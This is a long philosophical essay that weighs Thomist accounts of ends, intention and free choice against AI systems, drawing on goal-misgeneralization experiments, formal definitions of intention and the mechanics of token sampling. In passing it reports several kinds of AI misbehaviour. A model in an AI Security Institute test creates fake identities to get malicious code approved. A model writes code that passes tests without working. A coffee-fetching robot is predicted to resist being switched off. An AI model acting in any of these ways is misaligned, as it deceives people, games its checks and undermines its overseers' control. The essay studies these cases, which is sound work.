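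The paper acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments. Like the 1943 definition, the calculation is also limited to showing when describing something as having a goal predicts its behaviour well. Jonas could accept all its results and still deny that the program had a goal of its own.

In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. That is an error if the designers meant "line", but not if they meant "anything yellow", and the training didn't settle which they meant. A Thomist could cite this case to show that a machine succeeds or fails only by somebody else's standard.

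Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much better at getting it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines which training methods allow this failure. It compares training for the highest average reward with training for the smallest worst-case *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the best it could have got. Suppose the coin is out of the way in one level in a thousand. An agent that ignores the coin loses 10 points in that level but only 0.01 points per level on average, so training for the average may hardly correct it, whereas its worst-case regret is the full 10 points. The paper proves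 that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to the best average, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

The authors say that such agents behave "as if" they were pursuing the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence about AI risks, says more directly that models can acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. It still uses the coin experiment to explain this, and says that the agent went to where the coin used to be, but the test with the permeable wall suggests that the agent had learned a direction rather than a place.

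Some unintended behaviour is a means to a goal that somebody gave the machine. Fourie describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and tried to get a human maintainer to approve malicious code. Nobody had programmed those steps, but the model took them in pursuit of its assigned goal. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, by contrast, its movement no longer served anybody's goal.

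### If nobody intended the goal, whose is it?

This kind of failure could occur without anyone intending it, even though Langosco's team set up the experiment to produce it. The ordinary version of CoinRun also puts the coin at the right-hand end, so someone who trained an agent on it to collect coins could have got one that runs right without ever having thought of the possibility.

This is awkward for Aquinas, who holds that a thing without knowledge has an end only if some mind has directed it to that end. A Thomist could reply in several ways.

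**The agent's habit is a by-product.** Aristotle's example of chance is a man who digs a hole to plant a tree and finds treasure. He intended to dig, and somebody else intended to bury the treasure, but nobody intended the discovery. Likewise, the engineers intended to reward reaching the coin, and the game's designers intended to put it on the right, but nobody intended the habit that resulted from the two together.

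This explains quite well how the habit arose, but not what it is now. A man who digs holes rarely finds treasure, while the agent runs right in level after level, and Aquinas himself takes such regularity as a sign that something isn't due to chance. He has a better comparison in his discussion of evil. When a man limps, his power of walking causes the movement, and his crooked leg makes it crooked. The limp is regular, though nobody aims at it. Similarly, one could attribute the agent's skill to the engineers' aim and its wrong direction to a defect in the training levels. But the comparison fails in one respect, because a man with a limp still arrives where he meant to go, whereas the agent's defect changes where its skill takes it.

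**Only the parts have tendencies.** On this reply, the agent as such tends towards nothing, just as a bed as such does not grow. That fits Aquinas's view of artefacts, but, as with the warehouse robot, the materials don't explain where the agent goes. If someone copied the agent's program onto a different computer, the agent would still run past the coin.

**The end is real but derivative.** Aquinas says that an instrument has two actions. An axe cuts because it is sharp, and it makes a bed because a carpenter guides it. One could say that the CoinRun agent runs right because of the form that training gave it, and that it collects coins only as the engineers' instrument. Running right collected the coins in the training levels but did not reliably do so in the test levels. The agent's inclination would be real, since it is in the agent and explains what the agent does, but derivative, since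 it came from people pursuing their own ends.

This reply fits the experiment best, but it has two problems. Aquinas holds that every agent acts for something good. Once the coin has moved, running right does the engineers no good, and it is hard to see how it could be good for the agent. Strictly speaking, a Thomist may therefore have to call it an inclination and not an end. The system's two parts also treated the wall differently, so it is doubtful that the system is a single thing with a single end.

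A Thomist can also trace the inclination back to God. Aquinas imagines a master who sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other. Their meeting seems like chance to them, but the master planned it. In the same way, a goal that no engineer intended could still fall under God's providence. This preserves the principle that every end depends on a mind. But providence equally covers the rust on a torpedo, so it doesn't help decide whether a machine has ends of its own.

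The claim that a machine's end is extrinsic therefore holds only in a weaker form after the experiment. The agent's inclination came from outside, and nothing suggests that it serves the agent's own good, so it is not an intrinsic end like the acorn's. But an archer can tell us what an arrow was aimed at, whereas the people who trained the CoinRun agent would have said it was aimed at the coin and been wrong about where it would run.

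## Is it literally true that an AI system wants or decides?

People who work with AI systems often say that a program wants or has decided something. Whether this is literally true depends partly on whether the program has an intellect, and partly on what "wants" and "decided" mean, because a word can be literally true of two things without meaning quite the same in both cases. Aquinas worked out rules for such cases when thinking about how words apply to God.

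### How one word can apply to two things

In New Advent's *Question 13. The names of God*, Aquinas asks how words such as "good" and "wise", which we first learn to use of creatures, can apply to God. His answer relies on differences between several ways of using a word:

- **In the same sense.** "Dog" means the same of a spaniel as of a terrier.
- **In unrelated senses.** A dogfish is not a kind of dog.
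- **By analogy.** A healthy person has a body in good order, while healthy food, to use an example from *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, preserves health. The two meanings differ, but nobody could explain the second without mentioning the first.
- **By metaphor.** Someone who calls a brave man a lion means that he is like a lion in one respect.

Metaphor, like analogy, depends on an earlier use of the word. To tell them apart, we can work out what the word means when applied to the second thing, and then ask whether that meaning is really true of it. Porridge helps to preserve health, so "healthy" is literally true of it in a derived sense. A brave man called a lion does not have a lion's nature. Aquinas says that he shares only part of what "lion" signifies, namely courage or strength. Likewise, a meadow "smiles" only because its flowers have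 a beauty like that of a smile.

Aquinas adds that some words have a limitation built into their meaning. "Stone" means something material, so God, who has no body, can be called a stone only metaphorically. "Good" and "living" have no such limitation, so they can be literally true of God. We can likewise ask whether the meaning of a word applied to a machine includes something the machine lacks.

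Redefining a word can make a metaphor literally true, but the sentence then makes a smaller claim. If "lion" just meant "brave person", "that man is a lion" would be literally true of any brave man. Words do change in this way, and "memory" now has an established meaning for computers that involves no remembering. Somebody who says that a program literally wants something should therefore say which sense of "want" they mean.

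In 1498 the Dominican commentator Cajetan sorted analogies into two main kinds, though scholars dispute whether his scheme is faithful to Aquinas. In *analogy of attribution*, a word applies to several things because they are all related to one thing that has the quality in the primary sense. We call food and medicine "healthy" because of their relation to a healthy body. In *analogy of proportionality*, a word applies because two relations are alike. We say the mind "sees" a point because the mind is related to the point as the eye is related to a colour.

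### Goal, want and decide

**"The model's goal is to pass the test."** Suppose engineers ask a language model to write software and run automatic tests on the code. The model revises the code until the tests pass. If "goal" means an end, the sentence can be literally true even if the model understands nothing, because Aquinas thinks that every agent acts for an end, whether or not it knows that end. The engineers want the tests to pass, and the model has that goal in a derived way, through its relation to them, so "goal" applies to it by an analogy of attribution.

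But if the engineers wanted working software and the model has learned to write code that passes the tests without working, then no person has the model's goal, and we can't explain that goal by attribution. We can still use an analogy of proportionality, since the model's training is related to passing tests somewhat as a stone's heaviness is related to the ground. A strict Thomist may prefer to call this an inclination, as with the agent that ran past the coin. Either way, the sentence describes something really present in the model. It becomes a metaphor if "goal" means something that the model sees as worth achieving.

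The sentence "The chess program wants to bring out its queen" is harder to defend as literally true. Aquinas attributes appetite even to stones, so a Thomist who allows that a program has a nature can say that it literally has an appetite. But "appetite" here is a technical term, and "want" usually suggests awareness of the thing wanted. If the program is aware of nothing, "wants" in that sense is a metaphor. "Want" can also be used without implying awareness, as when a gardener says that a plant wants water, meaning that the plant will be worse off without it. That use doesn't fit the program either, because a chess program is no worse off if its queen stays on its starting square.

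Saying that a chess program "wants to" bring its queen out early may also suggest an aim that the program does not have. Suppose the program scores each position and gives extra points for attacking many squares. It will tend to bring its queen out early because a queen can attack more squares than any other piece, although nothing in the code mentions doing so. "Wants to" makes this tendency sound like a separate desire.

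**"The agent decided to delete the file."** Aquinas reserves choice for beings with reason, because a decision in his sense includes a judgement of reason. The word can therefore apply only metaphorically to something without reason. The metaphor fits here because several actions were open to the agent and its processing determined which one it took.

An analogy of attribution is sometimes possible here too. We say that a sign forbids parking because the council has forbidden it. If an administrator tells an agent to delete every file older than thirty days, "the agent decided" might likewise refer to the administrator's decision. But people are most likely to say that an agent decided to delete a file when nobody told it to, and then there is no human decision for the word to refer to.

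Philosophers have also argued about whether companies literally have intentions. Velasquez, as Fourie describes his view, distinguishes the intrinsic intentions of individual people, who have conscious minds, from the "as-if" intentions of groups. We may speak of a group as if it had intentions because it resembles a person, or because somebody has declared that we should treat it that way, as often happens in law. On Velasquez's view, a company's actions still start with its members, whose intentions are intrinsic. An AI agent that deletes a file unasked has no members whose intentions could explain the deletion.

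Writers who don't rely on Aquinas also distinguish having a goal from deciding. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts two views of agency. On the *mechanistic* view, an agent needs states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. Dai thinks a language model could qualify, with its user's prompt and its fine-tuning specifying how things should be. On the *volitional* view, an agent must actively make decisions according to its own desires, and Dai concludes that AI does not qualify.

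### Dennett's alternative

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, approached the question from the side of prediction. He imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to work out its next move. There are three ways to do it:

1. From the *physical stance*, we trace the electrical state of the machine using the laws of nature. This would work in principle but would take far too long.
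2. From the *design stance*, we follow the program's instructions and assume that each part does its job. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for this, even for their designers.
3. From the *intentional stance*, we ask what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules, and its information about the board.

The third method requires no knowledge of the machine's insides. Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were misplaced, because he had claimed only that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing them. Whether we call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", we will predict the same moves.

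In 1971, then, Dennett set aside the question of whether "wants" is literally true of the program, so he did not disagree with Aquinas about it. He later took the stronger position that having beliefs and desires just is being reliably predictable in this way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) sets out how this sort of view, called *interpretationism*, could be applied to language models. On this view, people have beliefs and desires because the hypothesis that they do explains their behaviour well, and apples lack them because the same hypothesis about apples explains nothing. A language model can introduce a new name for something and use it to refer to that thing. If we can explain this more easily by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing its code, then on this view that is evidence that the model has them.

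Interpretationism explains why we ascribe wants to people, dogs and chess programs alike, and why this lets us predict their behavior so well. Aquinas's account doesn't help with prediction. But interpretationism makes it difficult to say that only one of two things that behave alike wants anything. If a machine reproduced every movement of a frightened sheep, an interpretationist could hardly say that only the sheep was afraid. Aquinas could easily say so, though he would have to explain how we could tell.

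Dennett also argued later that human purposes are derived in much the same way as a machine's, because natural selection designed us. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine's wants are unreal merely because they came from elsewhere. It works less well against Aquinas, who already accepts that our ultimate end came from elsewhere.

### Formal definitions of intention

Some AI researchers have tried to make "intends" precise enough to test. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

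They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000 and the garage was worth £4,000 to him, so he gains £6,000 from the fire. If he were sure to be paid even without a fire, he would leave the garage alone and gain the full £10,000, so he intends to get the payment. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed even without a fire, he would still burn the garage, because he would gain nothing by leaving it alone. So he does not intend to destroy the car.

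In the formal version, π is the policy that the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative policy, U is utility (how good a result is for the agent), and Y is a set of outcomes. The main condition is:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its action. The right side is the utility it would expect from doing something else while still getting the outcomes in Y. Y must also be as small as possible. Otherwise, Bob would count as intending both the payment and the destruction of the car, since the two together satisfy the inequality. The full definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's action brings the outcomes about.

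We usually don't know a machine's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. In the CoinRun experiments, they concluded that the original agent did not intend to get the coin, because it carried on to the end of the level even with a coin directly in front of it. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

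They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

Another trial gave a less convincing result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the user named it, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

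The definition separates the outcomes a system aims at from those it merely causes, and it can be applied without deciding whether the system understands anything. But Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioural version may apply to any system that adapts. A thermostat leaves the heating off when sunshine has already warmed the room, so by this definition it would seem to intend a warm room. The definition captures much less than intention in Aquinas's strict sense, which requires reason. Ward and colleagues also distinguish their notion from intentional mental states, so a Thomist could accept their results and describe them as results about goals.

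Other definitions describe something closer to deciding, because they require commitment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats a desire as only a preference for some state of affairs, and an intention as a commitment that limits what one considers afterward. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes an agent as committed to a goal if a score called its *intention quotient* stays high until the agent believes that it has reached the goal or can't reach it. An AI agent that puts "delete the old logs" in its plan, and then works through the folder without reopening the question, might well meet this standard. That would explain why the agent carries on, but it would not show that the agent had judged the deletion to be good.

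In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure is objective. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed to a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it pursues that goal. A mouse that heads straight for some cheese scores highly, but its route may be the same whether it wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

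They also imagine a stone that craves cheese. Because it can't move, we can't tell whether it is doing its best to reach the cheese or acting at random. They allow that MacDermott's definition may already exclude this case, since under that definition a system can't be directed to something it cannot affect. For Aquinas, an inclination need not show in what a thing does, so he would say that a stone on a shelf tends to fall the whole time it sits there.

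Researchers can now also look inside a model for evidence of goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move one step at a time through small mazes to a goal square. One version of the maze contained a key but no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. An observer who assumed that the model was rationally pursuing only the goal square would not have predicted these detours.

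The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The activity held more information about the map and the longer plan before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. This looks something like deliberation ending in a decision, and it is better evidence than behaviour alone that the goal is in some way in the model. It does not show that the model understands the goal, because a map on a station wall also represents where things are without understanding them.

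### What a metaphor can predict

A metaphor supports predictions only about the ways in which two things are alike. Calling a man a lion gives us reason to expect that he will stand his ground, but not that he will eat raw meat. "The chess program wants to win" supports the prediction that the program will take an undefended queen. That prediction is useful to an opponent, and Dennett remarks that someone who refuses to adopt the intentional stance towards the program can always "accept its checkmates". But the description doesn't support the prediction that the program will enjoy taking the queen.

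The likeness can also cover behaviour that matters more than chess. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get the beans, work the machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If the robot is good at finding the steps that lead to coffee, we can predict that it will resist, whether or not it literally wants coffee or fears being switched off.

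Other inferences depend on the word being literally true. If a person decided to delete a file, we can ask what she thought was good about deleting it, and perhaps blame her. An administrator who wants to predict which files an agent will delete next can safely say that it "decided" to delete the last one. But the metaphor will not help the administrator determine who was at fault, because the agent resembles a person who decides in some ways, but not in having judged that the deletion was good.

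## Can an AI system's output be a choice?

Suppose an administrator asks an AI agent to free up space on a full disk. The language model that runs the agent writes "delete" where it could have written "compress" or "keep". For Aquinas, whether this was a choice depends on what made the alternatives possible and what settled which one the model wrote.

### Free choice is free judgement

Aquinas's term is *liberum arbitrium*, which translators render as "free will", "free choice" or "free decision". *Arbitrium* means a judgement, and in *Of Free-Will* Aquinas explains this freedom by how people judge. A stone makes no judgements, and a sheep's judgement about the wolf comes from nature, but a person judges by using reason to compare alternatives. On matters that could go either way, reason can reach either conclusion, as a speaker can argue for a proposal or against it. Aquinas adds that if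 people lacked this power, there would be no point in advising, commanding or rewarding them.

In New Advent's *Choice, which is an act of the will*, however, Aquinas says that choice presupposes a comparison but does not consist in one. The will must also accept what reason recommends, so someone can rank three flats correctly without choosing any of them.

In isidore.co's *Question Twenty-Four*, a translation from *De Veritate*, Aquinas argues that a person's judgement can go either way, unlike a sheep's, because a person understands how means relate to ends and so can judge his own judgement. For example, a driver might judge that the motorway is the quickest way home, then remember the roadworks and wonder whether he was right, or whether he needs to be quick today. Aquinas thinks animals only follow an implanted judgement, because all swallows build their nests alike and bees are skilled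 only at making honeycombs.

In aquinas.cc's *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, Aquinas says that animals have a kind of conditional freedom, since they can do a thing if they judge that they should and refrain if they don't. A dog, for example, can bark or keep quiet. But it doesn't know the reasons for its judgement, so it doesn't control how it judges things.

The same article discusses how people train animals with treats and blows, which looks rather like giving them reasons. Aquinas replies that the animal remembers the blows, comes to perceive something as hostile, and obeys out of fear. Such obedience requires a body that can move in more than one way, but not a free judgement. Rewards used in training also shape what an AI system does, so a Thomist can say that a disposition acquired by training is no freer than an inborn one.

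In question 6 of *De Malo*, his disputed questions on evil, Aquinas also distinguishes whether the will acts from what it wills. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, illustrate this with someone who is ill. Her will moves itself and her intellect when she starts to think about how to get well, and her intellect moves her will when she settles on a particular medicine. Nothing she considers can compel her will except happiness and whatever she sees as indispensable to it, because everything else has some drawback, such as the foul taste of a medicine that works.

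### The hound and the clocks

Aquinas knew that some animals appear to do more than follow instinct. His article on whether animals choose, reproduced by New Advent, opens with arguments that they do. One is that choosing is wanting something for the sake of an end, and animals do this. Another is that the Latin word *electio*, "choice", seems to mean taking one thing in preference to another, as a sheep does when it eats one grass and refuses another.

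The most interesting argument concerns a hound chasing a stag. The hound comes to a crossroads where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned by elimination that the stag went that way. The story is older than Aquinas, and philosophers know the animal as Chrysippus's dog, after a Greek Stoic.

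Aquinas holds that choice requires several things one could take. Nature fixes the will only on the good in general, but it fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing, so a sheep goes for the grass its appetite is set on, just as fire goes up. Wanting something for the sake of an end is a choice only if the appetite could have gone to something else.

The hound needs a further answer, because its behaviour has the form of an argument. Aquinas says that a mover's power shows in the movement of whatever it moves. The archer's reason shows in the arrow's flight, and the same is true of clocks and all other devices made by human art. He holds that natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to ours, so the hound's cleverness comes from the mind that made it. As a sign of this, he points out that animals with the same nature always act in the same way, which we would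 not expect if each one reasoned for itself.

Aquinas doesn't dispute that the hound's behaviour is as orderly as it looks, or attribute it to luck. He treats machines as a clear case of order without reason and uses them to explain the less obvious case of animals, so a machine that seemed to reason would not have refuted him.

Still, his explanation fits a clock better than it fits a language model. A clockmaker worked out how many teeth each wheel needs, so the reasoning evident in the clock took place in the clockmaker's mind. Nobody worked out a language model's answers like this. A Thomist can reply that the people who wrote the model's training text did reason, and that its sentences reflect their reasoning. That seems right when the model produces a familiar syllogism, but it is less convincing when the model correctly answers a problem that none of those writers had solved.

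Aquinas's supporting evidence also applies poorly to language models. He treated narrow and uniform behaviour, such as bees making only honeycombs, as a sign that reason was missing. But a single language model can write a sonnet and a tax letter, and it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. This variety doesn't prove that the model has reason, though.

### How a language model selects a word

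A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Training has adjusted the model so that tokens likely to continue the text well get higher scores. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. "Exp" means raising e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. T is the *temperature*, a positive number that the people running the model can set.

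Suppose that the agent has written "The old logs are filling the disk, so I will", and that only three tokens are in the running. "Delete" scores 2, "compress" scores 1 and "keep" scores 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, so the gaps widen:

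| Temperature | "delete" | "compress" | "keep" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 1. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs that offer this setting take the token with the highest score.

At any other temperature, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 gives "delete", a number from 0.67 to 0.91 gives "compress", and anything higher gives "keep". The program adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The random numbers usually also come from an algorithm, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a *seed*. Even a "random" output is therefore usually deterministic.

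### Why a Thomist calls neither case a choice

At a temperature near 0, the scores determine that the model outputs "delete", and the text and the model's settings determine the scores. Aquinas would say that the outcome is determined to one thing, like the movement of fire. A different text would have produced a different word, but that doesn't make the output a choice, since the sheep would also have gone in a different direction if it had seen something different.

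At a temperature of 1, the agent's output varies, but the variation comes from a random number, which is the wrong source for a choice. The agent's scores for the options are the same whether that number is 0.30 or 0.80, yet it deletes the logs in one case and compresses them in the other.

Aquinas answers the objection that a hungry man standing at equal distances from two equally appetising portions of food couldn't move towards either. He replies that nothing prevents the man from considering some respect in which one portion is better. So when a person could have chosen either option, it is because he could have seen the options differently. When a language model gives two tokens equal scores, the random draw selects one without finding anything better about it.

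*De Veritate* has what looks like a quicker argument among the preliminary arguments for free choice, before Aquinas's own reply (isidore.co). It rules out three possible causes of human actions. Necessity always produces the same result, and nature nearly always does. Chance produces rare, unintended results. Human actions fit none of these descriptions, so the person who acts must be their source.

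A model's outputs can't be sorted the same way, because the list of causes leaves out draws with fixed odds. Low-temperature outputs could go under necessity, but high-temperature ones don't fit under chance. "Compress" comes up in about a quarter of draws, which isn't rare, and engineers raise the temperature because they want variety. By elimination alone, the sampled word would then count as a free act. A Thomist does better to rely on the requirement that a chooser can judge its own judgement. A random draw can't meet it, since it involves no assessment of what it selects.

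A Thomist can also argue from the distinction in *De Malo*. A person can decline to think about a question, but a language model runs whenever a program feeds it text. It stops when it produces a token that marks the end, which it scores like any other token, so the same calculation determines both whether it continues and what it writes. Nothing in the model corresponds to a will that moves itself to act or holds back.

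### Models that revise their plans

One can object that a single token is the wrong unit to examine. People don't deliberate over each word they speak either, and an AI agent's action may result from thousands of tokens.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Our agent might list three options: delete the logs, compress them, or ask the administrator. It might start to recommend deletion, then write that an auditor could need the logs and that deletion can't be undone, and compress them instead. The program still picks each token in the same way, but the model computes the next scores partly from what it has already written. Suppose "delete", "compress" and "ask" scored 2, 1 and 0 before the remark about the auditor, and 0, 2 and 1 after it. At temperature 1, the probability of "delete" would fall from 0.67 to 0.09, and that of "compress" would rise from 0.24 to 0.67.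 These numbers are invented, but written reasoning can have effects of this kind.

The agent's output is much closer to Aquinas's description of free judgement than the hound's inference is. The agent produces an assessment of its own earlier assessment, while the hound never considers whether its inference was sound. The agent's new assessment mentions the end, the means and how they are related, which *De Veritate* says a person knows and an animal does not.

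A Thomist can reply that a text about a judgement is not a judgement. The agent's remark changes what the agent does, but the agent may still be like a spellchecker that runs twice and catches on its second pass an error it introduced on its first. The spellchecker corrects its own output without grasping why the correction is right.

A Thomist can't rule out choice on the grounds that the agent never questions the task it was given, since Aquinas says that a physician doesn't choose health either. The physician's reasoning starts from health, and only the ways of restoring it are open to choice. Health does become a matter of choice for someone responsible for the patient's soul, who may have to ask whether bodily health serves a further good. The physician can ask this wider question too. An agent can likewise write several paragraphs on whether the disk is worth clearing, and the dispute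 is then about whether it understands what it has written.

The case against calling the agent's revisions choices therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that machines do not understand. If that claim is true, the revisions are another example of order without reason, which Aquinas already accounts for. But if machines do understand, it is hard to see why the revisions would fall short of choice merely because a calculation produced them.

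### Are human choices any less determined?

The argument from fixed outputs may also apply to humans. According to Aquinas, the intellect presents one option as best, and the will wants only what the intellect presents as good, so it is unclear how the will could reject that option. If it can't, and if people don't control which option seems best to them, their choices are as determined as the model's output at low temperature. Philosophers call this *intellectual determinism*, and Hoffmann and Michon report that Aquinas's early critics accused him of it.

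Kristinsson, in *The Rationalist of Aquino*, finds three replies in Aquinas and thinks that none of them seems to be enough:

- The will can refuse to act on what the intellect recommends. But this lets it stop, and doesn't let it go for something else.
- The will can turn the intellect's attention away from an option. But it would do so only because the intellect judged it good to stop thinking about that option, so the problem comes back one level higher.
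- Every option apart from happiness has drawbacks, so the intellect might have presented it as bad. But the fact that this might have happened does not give the will any power to make it happen.

Kristinsson's solution is to attribute freedom to the intellect and the will together, rather than to the will alone. On this view, following one's own judgement is a condition of being free.

Andrews, in *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas' De Malo*, calls Aquinas a *compatibilist*, someone who thinks an act can be free even if the person could not have avoided it. Wanting happiness is such an act. But Andrews denies that Aquinas is a determinist. People also make choices that their circumstances don't settle, either because the intellect hasn't narrowed the options to one or because passion interferes with its directions. These are the choices for which people are morally responsible. Andrews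 takes seriously the philosopher Thomas Williams's remark that the intellect, for Aquinas, works deterministically, since we don't control how things look to us. If so, when there is only one way to reach a good, a person's will would be as fixed as an animal's appetite, though concepts as well as sensations would help fix it.

Hoffmann and Michon think that Aquinas rejects determinism altogether. In their view, he takes practical reasoning to be *defeasible*, meaning that a further consideration can always overturn its conclusion. Someone who wants to cross the sea needs a ship, but she may notice that a storm is coming or give up the idea of crossing. Her reason for taking the ship also needn't be a reason for taking it rather than doing something else. Reasons can therefore explain a choice without making it inevitable. In *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, Hoffmann tests this on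 the angels who sinned, because they had no ignorance, passion or bad habit that could explain their sin. They acted for reasons, but nobody can fully explain why they acted on inadequate ones when other angels did not.

By contrast, Big Questions Online's *What Does It Mean to Have Free Will?* presents Aquinas as holding that God causes people's choices and that people still choose freely. It suggests that a Thomist attracted to scientific determinism could add that God does this through natural causes.

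On a compatibilist reading, some free human acts were bound to happen, so the fact that the model was bound to write "delete" doesn't by itself show that its output wasn't a choice. The indeterminist reading doesn't support calling the output a choice, because Hoffmann and Michon describe a person's ability to reconsider her reasons, and raising a model's temperature doesn't give it that ability. Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas was a determinist, but this makes little difference to what he would say about machines, since on either reading he would say that the model lacks reason.

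### The case for free will in AI

The philosopher Christian List thinks that free will requires less than this. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies to AI the same conditions that he applies to people:

- *Intentional agency*: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
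- *Causal control*: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think of it as meeting them. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, except that List treats a good explanation of this kind only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that somebody can drive but isn't the ability itself.

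List replies to the worry about determinism that possibility depends on the level of description. Suppose we run our agent with 100 different seeds, and it samples "delete" 67 times, "compress" 24 times and "keep" 9 times. Only one outcome is possible given the seed, but all three are possible given only that the agent is considering what to do with the logs. List says that free will concerns possibilities at the level at which we talk about agents and their options. The same goes for people, whose brains might be deterministic too.

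A tossed coin is also open in this sense if we leave out enough detail. But it doesn't count as choosing, because nobody needs to suppose that it chooses to explain how it lands. When we explain why someone voted for one party, by contrast, we assume she could have voted for another and preferred this one. List argues that any explanation of this type presupposes alternatives, whether it is about a voter or an AI system.

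Causal control requires that the system would not have acted as it did without the relevant belief or intention, and that with it, the system would act the same way in similar circumstances. We could test our agent by telling it that copies of the logs exist elsewhere. If it deletes the logs when told this and reliably compresses them when it isn't, then what it represents about the copies makes the difference. If it switches between deleting and compressing whenever the seed changes, its control is weak. A high temperature would therefore count against free will by List's standard too.

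List thinks we have the same grounds for ascribing free will to a system as to people if the system is so complex that explaining its behavior without mentioning choice is infeasible in practice. Selecting the best option is not enough. A chess computer can be described as considering every legal move and choosing the best, but its play can be explained equally well by a rule that takes each position to the next. List says the same about a thermostat.

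This seems to make free will depend on how good we are at explaining things. If a mathematician found a simple formula for everything our agent does, the agent would seem to lose its free will. List can answer that it never had any, because the lack of a simpler explanation was only evidence of free will, and misleading evidence in this case. That answer is consistent, but it means our grounds for ascribing free will to an AI system could weaken as we learn more about how it works.

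He also considers the objection that AI systems act only when prompted, and compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He doesn't require consciousness, and he treats moral responsibility as a further matter that also requires moral understanding. He avoids claiming that any current system has free will, whereas Martela, whose 2025 paper he discusses, claims that agents built on language models have "functional free will".

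List and Aquinas disagree less than their shared terms suggest. List finds it plausible that great apes have free will in his sense. Aquinas denied free choice to all animals, but he granted that they act if they judge that they should and otherwise don't, which is close to List's causal control. A Thomist could accept most of List's argument and say that it describes something like an animal's conditional freedom. They differ mainly over alternatives, which List ascribes to a system when explaining its behaviour requires them, and Aquinas ascribes only to a being that can examine its own judgement and change it for a reason.

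### Machine choice and human decision

Pope Francis distinguished choosing from deciding when he spoke to G7 leaders in June 2024. He said that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. He said that human beings also choose, but can decide too, which requires a practical evaluation.

Francis thus applies the word "choice" to machines, while Aquinas reserves it for rational beings. What Francis calls a decision is roughly what Aquinas calls a choice. It is therefore true in Francis's terms, and false in Aquinas's, that a language model chose to write "delete", though the two men need not disagree about the model. List's usage differs from both, since he would not say that a chess computer makes a real choice, and Francis's definition seems to include chess computers.

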